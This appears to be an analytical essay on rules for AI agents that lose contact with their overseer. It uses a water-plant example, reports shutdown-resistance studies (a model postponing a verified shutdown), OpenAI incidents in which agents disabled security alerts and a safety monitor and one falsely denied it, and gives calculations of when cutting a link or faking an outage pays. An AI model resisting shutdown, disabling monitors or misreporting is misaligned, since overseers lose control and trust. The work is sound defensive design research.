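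Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check, which is about 0.9% of all responses in those conversations. A separate model classified the stated reasons for failures in these conversations. In 25.8% of the failures, the model said it was putting the task first, and in another 8% it mentioned nearly finished work. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked in the middle. Biyani and colleagues note that stated reasons don't establish what caused the model's behaviour. In 18.5% of the failures in developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which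 looks more like a mistake than resistance.

Most failures on the benchmarks were quiet. Without the signature check, 77% of the models that failed to comply went on with the task without refusing or asking for more time. Anyone who looked only for open refusals would have missed these failures. An agent that drifts out of contact with its overseer may also give no open sign of it.

How often any of this happens in ordinary use is unknown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, points out that shutdown studies use stylised dilemmas, that models often suspect a test, and that no real-world base rates exist. It cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which shutdown resistance was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at roughly 16%, well below the rates in dilemmas that researchers built to pressure models. Biyani and colleagues made some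 progress on making tests less obvious by building them from developer conversations, and outside judges found these much harder to recognise as tests. However, nothing the models proposed on the two benchmarks was carried out, so these results show what a model would try next but not whether it would have succeeded.

### Incidents at OpenAI

Training for long tasks may make an agent less willing to stop when blocked. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways around them. OpenAI paused access to the model and added new training and monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI doesn't mention any rule about unanswered requests, but an agent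 that treats an obstacle as a problem to solve could treat a missing approval the same way.

In two later incidents at OpenAI, agents weakened safeguards meant to alert people. According to Reuters, on 3 October 2026 an agent suppressed automatic security alerts after interpreting an instruction not to send workplace messages as covering the alerts too. On 6 October another agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code and later wrongly denied it. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

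OpenAI said it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company hadn't determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate by comparing paired test cases, rerunning the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examining the models' internal activity.

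The incidents show that an agent can stop a warning from reaching people during ordinary work, even when no rule widens its permissions in its overseer's absence. Neither agent is reported to have gained any permissions by what it did, so the incidents don't test the incentive that such a rule creates.

### A direct test

None of these experiments includes an unanswered approval request or changes the agent's permissions when its overseer stops responding. A direct test would vary whether the agent's permissions widen, stay the same or narrow when the overseer is absent, and whether the agent can affect contact with the overseer. It would then compare how often contact is lost in each of the six conditions.

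A simulated version of the water plant would be enough for the experiment, with a simulated engineer who answers most requests and misses some. In a fixed share of runs, a storm breaks the link. The agent's instructions differ between conditions only in the sentence that states the rule. In half the runs, the agent can restart the modem, repair the line and decide when to send its requests. In the other half, a separate device does all three on a fixed schedule, and the agent knows this.

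The researchers would need to record deliberate cuts. They should also use logs that the agent can't edit to measure how long it takes to send a request and to repair a broken line, and to check whether the outages it reports really happened.

Suppose an agent that can affect contact loses it in 12% of runs under the widening rule and 5% under the freezing rule, and that contact is lost in 5% of runs under both rules when the agent can't affect it. The extra 7 percentage points would be evidence that the agent responds to the incentive. If it lost contact in 12% of runs under both rules, it would more likely just be careless with the modem. The narrowing rule is a further check, because an agent that values its permissions should repair the line fastest under that rule. The runs would need to exclude stop orders and pending revocations, which would give the agent a reason to lose contact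 under any of the rules.

The test would need about 435 runs in each of its two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% at the usual significance level. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, which is closer to what Biyani and colleagues found for most models, it would need about 2,300 runs in each condition. Researchers should also repeat the test with an explicit instruction to preserve contact, because the wording of instructions made such a difference in Palisade's experiments.

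A second version could distinguish planning from habit. Researchers would train copies of one model by reinforcement learning, some under a widening rule and some under a freezing rule, and then swap the rules without further training. An agent that had worked out that the overseer's absence brings new permissions should start maintaining the link once it reads that this is no longer true, while one that had only picked up a habit of slow repairs should stay slow. The two would need different remedies, because a new rule would change the first agent's behaviour immediately but the second's only after more training.

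## Rules that freeze or narrow permissions when contact is lost

An agent gains nothing by losing contact with its overseer if contact is always worth at least as much to it, whatever the overseer might send. Four kinds of rule come closer to meeting this condition than a rule that widens permissions. When the link fails, the agent's permissions can stay as they are, shrink to a short list of safe actions, last until the current step is finished, or expire after a set time. All four let the agent do less work than a widening rule would, and none removes every reason to interfere with the link.

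The same outage at the water plant shows how the rules differ. At 2.00 the storm cuts the line. Filter 3 is halfway through a twenty-minute wash, the river is getting muddier, and a request for more coagulant is waiting for the engineer. The values come from the earlier calculation. An hour in contact is worth 7 to the agent on an ordinary night, 3 if the engineer is about to take the pumps away from it, and 0 if she is about to order a complete stop. If the agent cut the line itself, it would raise the chance of absence by 90 percentage points and lose 2 in effort and expected penalty.

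### Freezing

Under a freezing rule, the agent's permissions don't change at 2.00. The agent finishes washing filter 3 at 2.10 and puts it back into service. At 2.15, when a widening rule would let it raise the dose, its request is still unanswered. It has only its existing permissions to deal with the mud, so it slows the pumps and washes the filters more often. If that isn't enough, the water leaving the filters gets cloudier until an alarm shuts the plant down, perhaps at 3.00. If the line comes back before then, the engineer finds the request and answers it.

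An hour out of contact with frozen permissions is worth 6 to the agent, less than an hour in contact, so on an ordinary night it would rather be in contact. But if a revocation can't reach it, it keeps the pumps, which is worth 25 over ten hours. Keeping them through a stop order is worth 52. The agent also has little reason to repair a broken line, since a repair that loses it 1 is worthwhile only if the outage would otherwise last more than sixty-seven minutes. Freezing therefore works best where the agent's existing permissions are safe to leave in place all night and nobody is likely to withdraw them.

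### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) contained a freezing rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms such as drones. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets a human has selected. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon could still attack targets that an authorised human had already selected, but designers had to ensure that it would not select and engage any others.

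The policy gave no reason for freezing the list of targets instead of cancelling it, but the weapons it covers suggest two. Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch. Their overseer decides before firing, and there may be no link to lose afterwards. Cancelling every attack when communications failed would also let an enemy stop attacks by jamming the signal.

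This clause would have removed part of the drone's motive in Colonel Hamilton's story, because the drone could not have chosen new missile sites with the tower down. But if its overseer had selected a site and then decided to cancel the strike, the drone could still have gone ahead by destroying the tower before her order arrived. Freezing rules usually have this weakness when a revocation is pending.

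The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, has no such clause. The practical change may be small. Under the old text, a weapon that didn't follow the clause needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under the new one, a weapon that starts to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that any weapon with such a mode now needs senior review. Some defensive weapons that work under supervision are exempt, but supervision here means that a human can step in and end an engagement, so a weapon whose only link has failed arguably no longer qualifies. Senior officials can approve a widening rule under either version, but only the 2012 version made freezing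 the explicit default.

The 2023 directive also contains something like an expiring permission. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further human input, and when the link is down it can only end the engagement. The limits apply whether or not anyone can reach the weapon, so it can't escape them by losing contact. According to Scharre, the old text limited only the time, and the new one rules out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

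The directive does not require a weapon to abandon its mission whenever its link fails. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications and jamming, but the Department of Defense adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a belief that autonomous weapons would make operations possible where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may not work. A rule that strictly narrowed a weapon's permissions when contact was lost would give up that advantage. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it places no such limits on an unarmed surveillance drone or a hacking agent.

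According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail human judgement over the use of force. The update was due in early September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date.

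### Stepping down to a short safe list

Suppose the water plant's safe list has four entries. The agent may read the sensors, try to reach the engineer, finish a filter wash it has already begun, and shut the plant down in an orderly way. At 2.00 the line fails, and the rule allows two minutes for it to recover. At 2.02 the agent loses its other permissions, including permission to run the pumps at its own discretion. It finishes washing filter 3 at 2.10, closes the river intake, and has shut the plant down by 2.20. The town drinks from its tanks while the agent monitors their levels and keeps trying to reach the engineer.

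An hour on the safe list is worth only 2 to the agent, less than the 3 it would get in contact after losing the pumps, so it has no reason to cut the line to avoid that revocation. But it would prefer the safe list to a revocation that left it with permissions worth less than 2, such as 1. Cutting the line to avoid a complete stop still gains it 16 over ten hours. Dropping to the safe list also gives the agent a much better reason to repair the line, because contact is now worth 5 an hour more than absence. If making the repair loses the agent 1, it regains that within twelve minutes of contact.

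Unmanned aircraft have long used rules of this kind, called lost-link procedures. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it must still be allowed to do some flying after it loses contact. Before take-off, the crew programs a route for it to follow if the control link fails. Typically it flies to a set point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and then returns or lands at a site the crew has chosen. The transponder can broadcast code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that the link is down, and controllers who know the planned route can keep other aircraft out of the way. The open-source autopilot PX4 lets users choose among responses such as holding position, returning and landing.

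A lost-link procedure can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a flight from a base in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its programmed return, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace around Washington, before its operators regained control.

The rule must also set when the agent gets its permissions back. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that autonomous weapons should lose permissions immediately when their links or sensors degrade but regain them slowly. If a weapon loses and regains a permission at the same threshold, a flickering signal can switch the permission on and off, and an enemy who can make the signal flicker can influence when the weapon may fire. Oktenli would restore a permission only after the evidence has stayed good for a while,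 an independent source has confirmed it, or a human has given fresh input.

Oktenli also proposes tying each permission to the evidence that justified it. Suppose the engineer approves a higher dose at 1.50 based on one set of river readings, and the line then fails until 3.30. If the water has changed completely by then, the agent shouldn't act on that approval.

However, an agent that loses permissions instantly and regains them slowly is easy to disrupt. If it lost permission to run the pumps after one second without contact and needed ten minutes of steady contact to regain it, a one-second burst of jamming every nine minutes would keep the plant shut. A faulty sensor may justify an immediate response because the agent might be acting on false readings. But a short break in communications gives the agent no information about whether the pumps are safe to run, so a two-minute delay before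 it loses permission is reasonable.

### Finishing the current step and stopping

Under this rule, the agent finishes washing filter 3 at 2.10 and then does nothing more. If the plant's conventional control software keeps the pumps running at their last settings, nobody is adjusting the plant to the muddier water. A sensible version of the rule has the software shut the plant down, which again takes until about 2.20. Unlike an agent with a safe list, this one then has no permissions.

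Cutting the line gains the agent at most the ten minutes left in the wash, which are worth 1, so it loses 1.1 on average even if a stop order is coming. This result depends on who decides what counts as a step. If the agent can enter "treat tonight's water" as one step, it can keep working until morning, just as it could under a freezing rule. An agent that expects a stop order at 2.00 could also start a long step at 1.59. With these numbers, cutting the line to avoid a stop order benefits the agent if more than about twenty-two minutes of the step remain.

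The overseer therefore has to define the steps in advance and set a maximum time for each. Something other than the agent has to end any step that overruns. This is fairly easy at a water plant, where a filter wash has a beginning and an end. It is harder with a coding agent, because one short command can start a program that runs for days.

### Permissions that expire

With expiring permissions, the agent needs regular proof that its overseer could still reach it. Suppose a device at the engineer's end sends a signed renewal every five minutes, and each renewal lets the agent keep working for twenty minutes. The last renewal arrives at 1.58, so the agent carries on when the line fails at 2.00. The renewals due at 2.03, 2.08 and 2.13 don't arrive. The agent finishes washing filter 3 at 2.10 but doesn't begin another wash. At 2.18 its permissions lapse, so the plant's controller stops accepting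 its commands and shuts the plant down in an orderly way. If the line had come back at 2.12, the next renewal would have arrived at 2.13 and the plant would have kept running.

The agent can still avoid a stop order for up to twenty minutes by cutting the line just after a renewal, a benefit worth 2. But the attempt has only a 90% chance of succeeding and loses the agent 2 either way, so on average it ends up 0.2 worse off. Planning further ahead can't extend the benefit, because the agent needs contact to get another renewal, and restoring contact lets the stop order through.

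An expiring permission caps T, the time in the net-gain formula for which interference benefits the agent. Interference brings no net gain if the permission lasts for less than the break-even period, which is about twenty-two minutes for a stop order and forty-four for the loss of the pumps. The rule doesn't fully meet the condition that absence never be worth more than contact, but it keeps the difference smaller than the agent's losses from interfering. An agent that leaves a storm-damaged line broken has no such losses, so it can still gain up to twenty minutes of work by neglecting the repair.

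Renewals also have to depend on the agent still receiving the engineer's orders. Otherwise, if the two travelled by separate routes, the agent could block her orders and keep receiving renewals. Her device can prevent this by withholding renewals until the agent has confirmed her latest order.

### Leases in distributed computing

Computer scientists call this arrangement a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University proposed it in *Leases* (1989) for networks in which many computers share files. Each computer keeps copies of the files it uses so it doesn't have to fetch them every time. Before changing a file, the central server must get approval from every computer with a copy, or some may keep using the old version. But if one of those computers has crashed or lost its connection, the server could wait forever.

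A lease requires the server to consult a computer before changing a file, but only for a fixed term. If the computer doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then changes the file. An unreachable computer can therefore delay the change but not prevent it. Similarly, an agent that can't receive the engineer's stop order can delay the stop only until its permissions lapse.

Leases depend on accurate timing. A computer that holds a lease has to treat it as slightly shorter than the server does, to allow for message delay and differences between their clocks. If the computer's clock runs slow, it may keep using its copy of a file after the server has changed the original. Gray and Cheriton designed leases to tolerate crashes and lost messages, but not deliberate deception, so the water plant's controller should check renewals against a clock that the agent can't change.

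Gray and Cheriton also studied how long a lease should last. A short lease reduces the delay after a failure but requires more renewal messages. In the file system they examined, a term of about ten seconds gave most of the benefit of a much longer one. At the water plant, renewal messages take almost no resources, but a short term makes accidental outages more likely to shut the plant down. Suppose outages last fifteen minutes on average, have the same chance of ending in each minute they continue, and always begin just after a renewal.

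| Length of permission | Agent's net gain from cutting the line before a stop order | Innocent outages that shut the plant down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | −1.55 | 72% |
| 10 minutes | −1.1 | 51% |
| 20 minutes | −0.2 | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 14% |
| 60 minutes | 3.4 | 2% |

Twenty minutes is the longest of these periods that gives the agent nothing to gain by cutting contact. If shutting down in a quarter of outages is too often, the designer can shorten the outages instead of extending the permission. A backup radio that cut the average outage to five minutes would reduce the share of outages that end in a shutdown to about 2%.

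More frequent renewals also make accidental shutdowns rarer. With renewals every five minutes, three in a row must fail before a twenty-minute permission lapses. If 1% of messages are lost at random, this happens about once in ten years. With renewals every nineteen minutes, one lost message is enough, and the plant would shut down about five times a week.

The next table compares the four rules. The first three columns of numbers show the agent's average net gain if it cuts the line and the effects last ten hours. The last column shows how much the agent could gain per hour of a genuine outage if it made the plant's equipment register the link as still working. For the rules under which permissions end, this hourly figure applies once the permissions have ended.

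| Rule | Ordinary night | Loss of the pumps pending | Stop order pending | Hourly gain from faking contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | −11 | 25 | 52 | 0 |
| Step down to the safe list | −47 | −11 | 16 | 4 |
| Finish the step, with ten minutes left | −64.1 | −28.1 | −1.1 | 6 |
| Expire after twenty minutes | −63.2 | −27.2 | −0.2 | 6 |

Under the last two rules, an agent that had cut the line would do better to restore it as soon as its permissions ran out, but it would still lose by having cut it. For example, if the agent were about to lose the pumps, cutting the line would leave it 1.1 worse off under the expiring permission.

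### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies also give their models general guidance on acting without oversight. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, has included rules for agents since September 2025. An agent should work within an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must ask. The Model Spec also provides for a "shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the agent should stop unless someone explicitly renews the scope. This is an expiring permission, although the agent may be the only one enforcing the time limit.

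Both companies also have guidance for a model that no longer has a legitimate overseer, for instance because someone has stolen it. Under the Model Spec, a model with strong evidence of this should treat every scope as void and aim to become safely inactive until the proper authority is restored. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown.

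These rules narrow the model's permissions, but when they apply depends on the model's own judgement. Such a trigger is easy to abuse when a rule widens permissions, but here a model that declared its overseer absent would gain only permission to do less. A model that wanted to refuse an order might still use the rules as an excuse, by claiming that the order came from an impostor. Anthropic asks Claude not to resist shutdown in any case, which removes the most dangerous use of that excuse, provided that Claude follows the guidance.

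An engineer whose phone line is dead is still a legitimate overseer, so the guidance on stolen models doesn't apply to her. For ordinary delays, the constitution is closer to a rule that freezes permissions. Because waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks, it asks Claude to look for ways to keep working productively, such as finding a way to ask its question or making choices that people can easily reverse. But Claude should take special care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude notices that a process is still running without anyone's knowledge, it may bring the work to an orderly close.

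### Costs and side effects

If the tanks run dry before an engineer arrives, the town may have no water for its hospital or fire hydrants. Frequent shutdowns are also a problem because filters let more dirt through just after a restart. If larger tanks, a second link or a nearby standby engineer wouldn't prevent the harm, the designer may need to allow a limited emergency action.

An agent may also have to stop partway through a task. A half-washed filter is full of loosened dirt, which could get into the drinking water if the filter went back into service. If the agent's permission lasts twenty minutes and is renewed every five, the agent can count on only fifteen minutes of work at any time, so it can never be sure of finishing a twenty-minute wash. One solution is to give each wash its own permission, which covers only that filter's valves and lasts just long enough to finish. The agent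 could start a wash to delay a complete stop, but this permission would only let it wash that filter. Coding agents can often avoid the problem by working on a copy, so an interruption leaves the original intact.

Narrowing rules also let outsiders halt the agent by jamming its link, just as blocking a certificate authority's server would cut off websites if browsers required a response from it before loading them. In the essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli replies that an enemy who can jam the link is probably attacking the weapon's sensors and navigation too. Letting the weapon keep its full permissions would not defeat the attack, Oktenli argues, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Oktenli would instead choose a minimum set of useful functions in advance, so that a weapon that may no longer fire can still navigate, watch a target, relay data or return. A water plant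 can likewise keep supplying the town from its tanks. Jamming is a worse problem under a widening rule, because an outsider could use it to give the agent more power.

An agent has a reason to hurry when its permission is about to expire. It might skip a check to finish one more wash before 2.18, or start work it would normally leave until morning. An agent with a budget that expires at midnight might spend all of it at 11.50. Limits on quantity, such as one wash per renewal or a maximum amount of spending per hour, help because the agent can't exceed them by rushing. Early renewals also help, since the agent seldom gets near the deadline while the link works.

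An agent that can't get approval during an outage may ask for it beforehand. At five in the afternoon, it could ask the engineer for permission to raise the dose by up to a fifth whenever the river's muddiness passes a set level that night. If she agrees, the permission applies with or without a link, so the agent doesn't need to lose contact to use it. US policy on weapons works similarly. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of a missile that finds its own target where communications are impossible and that nobody can recall after launch. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the policy directive in 2023, argues that the human judgement comes earlier, when a commander authorises the use of force and someone launches the missile.

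Horowitz also describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends Navy ships against missiles and aircraft. A human normally controls it, but the operator can switch it to automatic when there are too many threats to handle. The gun's permissions widen because a person decides to widen them, not because nobody responds.

With advance permission, the agent may ask for too much. It gains from every extra hour and every extra percentage point of dose, and an engineer at the end of her shift may approve a long request without reading it closely. If she does this every evening, the agent will have nearly as much freedom as under a widening rule, but it will have no reason to cut the line. She may also be unable to withdraw the permission during an outage. Advance permissions should therefore specify the conditions and the size of the action, and should expire by morning.

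An agent that loses permissions when contact fails has a reason to hide the failure. It might replay an old permission renewal or leave a fault out of its report. Signed renewals prevent simple forgery if the agent has no access to the signing key. To prevent replay, the plant's controller can send a new random number each time and accept only a signed reply that contains it. The controller should also decide for itself whether the link is up, rather than rely on the agent's report.

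Even a genuine signal may not mean that a person can respond. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, in New South Wales, had a heart attack at the controls. The train had a pedal that was supposed to apply the brakes if the driver became incapacitated, but the weight of his legs could hold it in position. The train derailed, and seven people died, including the driver. At the water plant, an automatic renewal shows that the engineer's device is working but not that she is awake.

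The plant could have her confirm at the start of each shift that she is on call, and her device could send the renewals after that. This is more practical than requiring her to press a button for each renewal, which would mean waking up every five minutes. If she sleeps through a request, she still counts as present, but the agent gains nothing from her silence because it still needs her approval to change the dose.

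## Allowing limited emergency action without rewarding lost contact

Suppose the storm at the water plant has blocked the roads as well as cutting the line. Under a narrowing rule, the agent has shut the plant down by 2.20. The town's tanks hold four hours of water, so they run dry at 6.20, leaving the hospital and the fire brigade with none. Dirty groundwater can also seep into the mains through leaks once the pressure drops. Stopping the agent here may do more harm than most mistakes it could make.

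However, the town only needs water in the mains until morning, which requires far fewer permissions than a widening rule would give the agent. The agent wouldn't have to choose its own chemical doses, for example. The designer has to allow what the town needs in a real emergency without giving the agent a reason to lose contact.

### Confirming that the overseer is absent

Something other than the agent should decide whether the overseer is absent. At the plant, a locked receiver could monitor a signal the engineer's device sends every minute, and enable the emergency permissions only after fifteen minutes without one. The agent would have no control over the receiver's settings, clock or power supply.

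In the first worked example, making the overseer count as absent gained the agent 1.6 over one hour and 34 over ten. Suppose the agent now tries this by reporting a false outage, and the check lets one false report in ten through. The engineer then counts as absent in the 5% of hours when the link really is down and in a tenth of the others, or 14.5% in all. The extra 9.5 percentage points are worth 0.38 an hour to the agent. After subtracting the usual 2 for effort and expected penalty, the agent loses about 1.6 over one hour. Over ten hours it still gains 1.8, because a report that passes once benefits the agent every hour, while the 2 is subtracted only once. To remove that gain, the check would have to stop about 95% of false reports.

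Repeating the check also works. If the receiver retests the link every hour and withdraws the permissions as soon as it detects the engineer's signal, a false report rarely lasts into a second hour. The agent then ends up about 1.6 worse off, however long it planned to continue. This assumes the tests are independent, but a fault that hides the signal once may hide it all night.

A rejected report is also evidence against the agent. If the company penalises every rejected report, the chance of a penalty rises from 20% to about 86%, and the ten-hour gain of 1.8 becomes a loss of 1.5. But an agent that honestly mistakes a slow link for a dead one would face the same penalty, and it might learn in training to stop reporting faults.

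None of this stops the agent from causing a real outage. If it cuts the line that carries the engineer's signal, the receiver correctly registers her as absent, and the agent's gain returns to 1.6 over one hour and 34 over ten hours. A more accurate receiver wouldn't help, because it would still detect only that she is out of reach, not why.

If she is asleep beside a working device, only a person could confirm that she is unreachable. The night operator of a neighbouring plant, for example, might ring her and get no answer. But someone available to confirm this may also be able to make the decision in her place.

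### Substitute overseers and separate channels

The rule can treat the overseer as absent only when the engineer and two on-call colleagues are all out of reach. If each of them independently misses 60% of requests at three in the morning, only 22% of requests at that hour go unanswered.

Substitutes don't help if one dead line cuts them all off. Suppose the plant also has a radio that the agent can't touch and that fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. Cutting the line then raises the chance of absence only from 0.25% to 4.75%. That increase is worth 0.18 an hour to the agent, so cutting the line leaves it 1.8 worse off over one hour and 0.2 worse off over ten. But if the agent can see that the radio has failed and will stay down all night, it can cut the line then and again gain 34. The plant should therefore send the radio's status to the staff and not to the agent, and treat a failed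 radio as an urgent fault even while the line works.

A lenient substitute can give the agent a new reason to lose contact with the engineer. Suppose the engineer approves half the agent's requests and her stand-in, the night manager, approves nine in ten. An hour under the engineer is worth 6 to the agent, compared with 9.2 under the manager. Making her unreachable then gains the agent about 0.9 over one hour and 27 over ten, even though a human approves every dose. The designer can prevent this by giving the manager less authority than the engineer. The manager could stop the agent or approve an emergency action, but a request for a new dose would wait for the engineer.

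### When the agent caused the absence

A rule can also deny the agent new permissions if it caused the absence. If the plant could enforce this perfectly, the agent would gain nothing and lose 2 by cutting the line. But the plant has to determine the cause during the outage, when the people who could weigh the evidence are unreachable, so it needs a test that a machine can apply.

For example, the plant's controller might treat an outage as caused by the agent if the agent sent any command to the communications equipment in the ten minutes before it. Suppose this test catches 90% of the outages that the agent caused and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The agent then loses about 1.6 if it cuts the line for one hour but still gains 1.6 if it cuts the line for ten hours.

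| What the agent does | Safeguard | Net gain, one hour | Net gain, ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a false outage | None | 1.6 | 34 |
| Reports a false outage | Check that passes 10% of false reports | −1.6 | 1.8 |
| Cuts the line | The same check | 1.6 | 34 |
| Cuts the line | Radio that fails 5% of the time | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Cuts the line | Test that catches 90% of self-caused outages | −1.6 | 1.6 |
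| Cuts the line | Both the radio and the test | −2.0 | −1.8 |

The test would also flag many outages that the agent didn't cause. If the agent caused 20 outages out of 1,000, the test would flag 18 of those and 49 of the other 980, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged outages would have other causes. A flag is therefore weak evidence for withdrawing or retraining the agent, but it may be enough to withhold extra permissions for one night. A plant can require much stronger evidence for penalties than for withholding permissions.

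Withholding permissions is harder to justify when lives depend on them. If the agent cut its line to the overseer and the town's tanks are running dry, a ban on emergency action harms the town. The designer can avoid this by banning only the actions that advance the agent's goal. Actions that protect people without advancing that goal can stay available whatever caused the outage, since the agent gains nothing by causing one to get them.

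### A short list of emergency actions

Suppose a pipe connects the plant to a neighbouring town's supply, and normally only the engineer may open its valve, because the neighbour charges for the water. Opening the valve is a good candidate for an emergency list because it keeps the hospital supplied and the engineer can close it again in the morning. It also does nothing to clear the plant's own water, which is all that the agent's goal measures. An hour of absence is therefore still worth only 2 to the agent, the same as when it could only watch the tanks and shut the plant down. But if the company scored the agent on how much clean water reached the town, the neighbour's water would count, and being allowed to open the valve in the engineer's absence would give the agent a reason to lose contact.

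Raising the coagulant dose is a worse candidate because it serves the agent's goal directly and nobody can remove the chemical from water that has reached the mains.

Without the neighbour's pipe, the only way to supply the hospital may be to run the plant. Suppose the list lets the agent run it at half speed with the last approved dose, which the agent values at 5 an hour. On an ordinary night it values contact at 7 an hour, so it would rather stay in contact. But if the engineer were about to take the pumps away, the agent would gain 16 over ten hours by cutting the line, compared with a loss of 11 if the list held only the safe actions. If she were about to order a complete stop, it would gain 43 by cutting the line, compared with 16 if the list held only the safe actions.

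This second list needs the other safeguards as well as a test of danger. The controller could keep the plant shut until its own gauge showed less than an hour's water in the tanks. An agent might drain the tanks early to reach that level, so the controller should also check how fast they emptied. The rules would then need to bar self-caused emergencies as well as self-caused absence.

### Restoring contact and reviewing what happened

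Emergency permissions should last only while the agent keeps trying to reach someone. The rule could require it to try the engineer, her substitutes and the radio every ten minutes, using numbers the staff set in advance. The controller would count the attempts and end the permissions if the agent skipped one, since a skipped call is much easier to prove than a neglected repair. When contact returns, the agent should report at once and follow the engineer's decision about anything it has started.

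Repairs are harder to allow safely, because an agent that can restart the modem to fix the link can also use a restart to break it. A separate device could do the restarting, leaving the agent able only to report the fault.

The engineer should review every use of the list the next morning, working from the controller's records as well as the agent's account. She can't undo harm already done, but she can shorten the list, and the review makes her more likely to catch the agent if it interfered.

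### Captains who could not reach the owner

Courts have faced a similar problem with people who look after someone else's property. Under the doctrine of agency of necessity, such a person can sometimes make binding decisions in an emergency without the owner's authority. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters lists four conditions. The owner must have entrusted the property to the person, the action must be commercially necessary, contacting the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the person must act in good faith in the owner's interest. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* notes that the doctrine is unusual because it operates without the owner's knowledge or will.

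The condition about contact appears in a case from the Franco-Prussian War. The *Argos* had brought petroleum from London to Le Havre, where the port was full of munitions and the authorities forbade landing flammable cargo. Nobody arranged to collect the petroleum, so the captain took it back to London. In 1873 the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, allowed the shipowners to charge for the return voyage. It reasoned that necessity gave the captain his authority, and that he would have had none if he could have obtained instructions.

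In a later case, the *Winson*, the House of Lords distinguished an owner who can't be reached from one who doesn't answer. Salvors had taken wheat off a stranded ship and stored it in Manila. They asked the solicitors for the wheat's owners to arrange delivery and got no reply. The owners argued that the salvors couldn't recover the warehouse charges because the owners had never been out of contact. The court held that the strict condition, that the owner can't be reached, applied only to someone who commits the owner to a contract with an outsider. To recover the expense of keeping the wheat safe, the salvors needed to show only that the owners had given no instructions. A rule for AI agents could similarly let an agent keep protecting the plant when its overseer doesn't answer, but require confirmation that the overseer can't be reached before the agent does anything more.

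In the High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a captain wrongly believed he couldn't contact the owner of his cargo. His ship was carrying flour from Sydney to Singapore in early 1942 when the convoy's commodore sent it to Batavia, now Jakarta. Singapore fell a week after the ship arrived. The captain asked the naval office if he could message Sydney, and an officer told him, incorrectly, that the services had taken over communications and weren't accepting private messages. He sailed back to Australia without instructions, and the shipping company charged the flour's owner about £795 for the voyage.

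Four of the five judges ruled against the company because they found that the captain had made the voyage to protect the ship and cargo together, not to preserve the flour. This resembles the limit on emergency lists, which leaves out actions that also serve the agent's own task. The naval officer's mistake shows why one source shouldn't be enough to confirm an absence, even if the agent can't influence that source.

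Under some laws, whether an agent may disobey instructions depends partly on whether there is time to make contact. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) allows disobedience when it is clearly in the other person's interest and "there is insufficient time to communicate". At the plant, the agent would compare how long the engineer would take to respond with how long the tanks will last. If she can drive over in half an hour and the tanks hold four hours of water, the agent should wait, even though the line is dead. Read literally, though, the Montana rule would also cover an agent that put off asking until it was too late.

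*Section 189 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* limits what an agent may do in an emergency to what a person of ordinary prudence would do to protect their own interests from loss. In one of its illustrations, a man in Calcutta who has orders to send provisions on to Cuttack may sell them in Calcutta if they would spoil on the way.

### Powers of attorney that begin on incapacity

A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person to represent another. Some, called springing powers, take effect only when the signer becomes incapacitated. They work much like a rule that widens an AI agent's permissions in its overseer's absence, because the representative gains authority once the signer can no longer exercise it.

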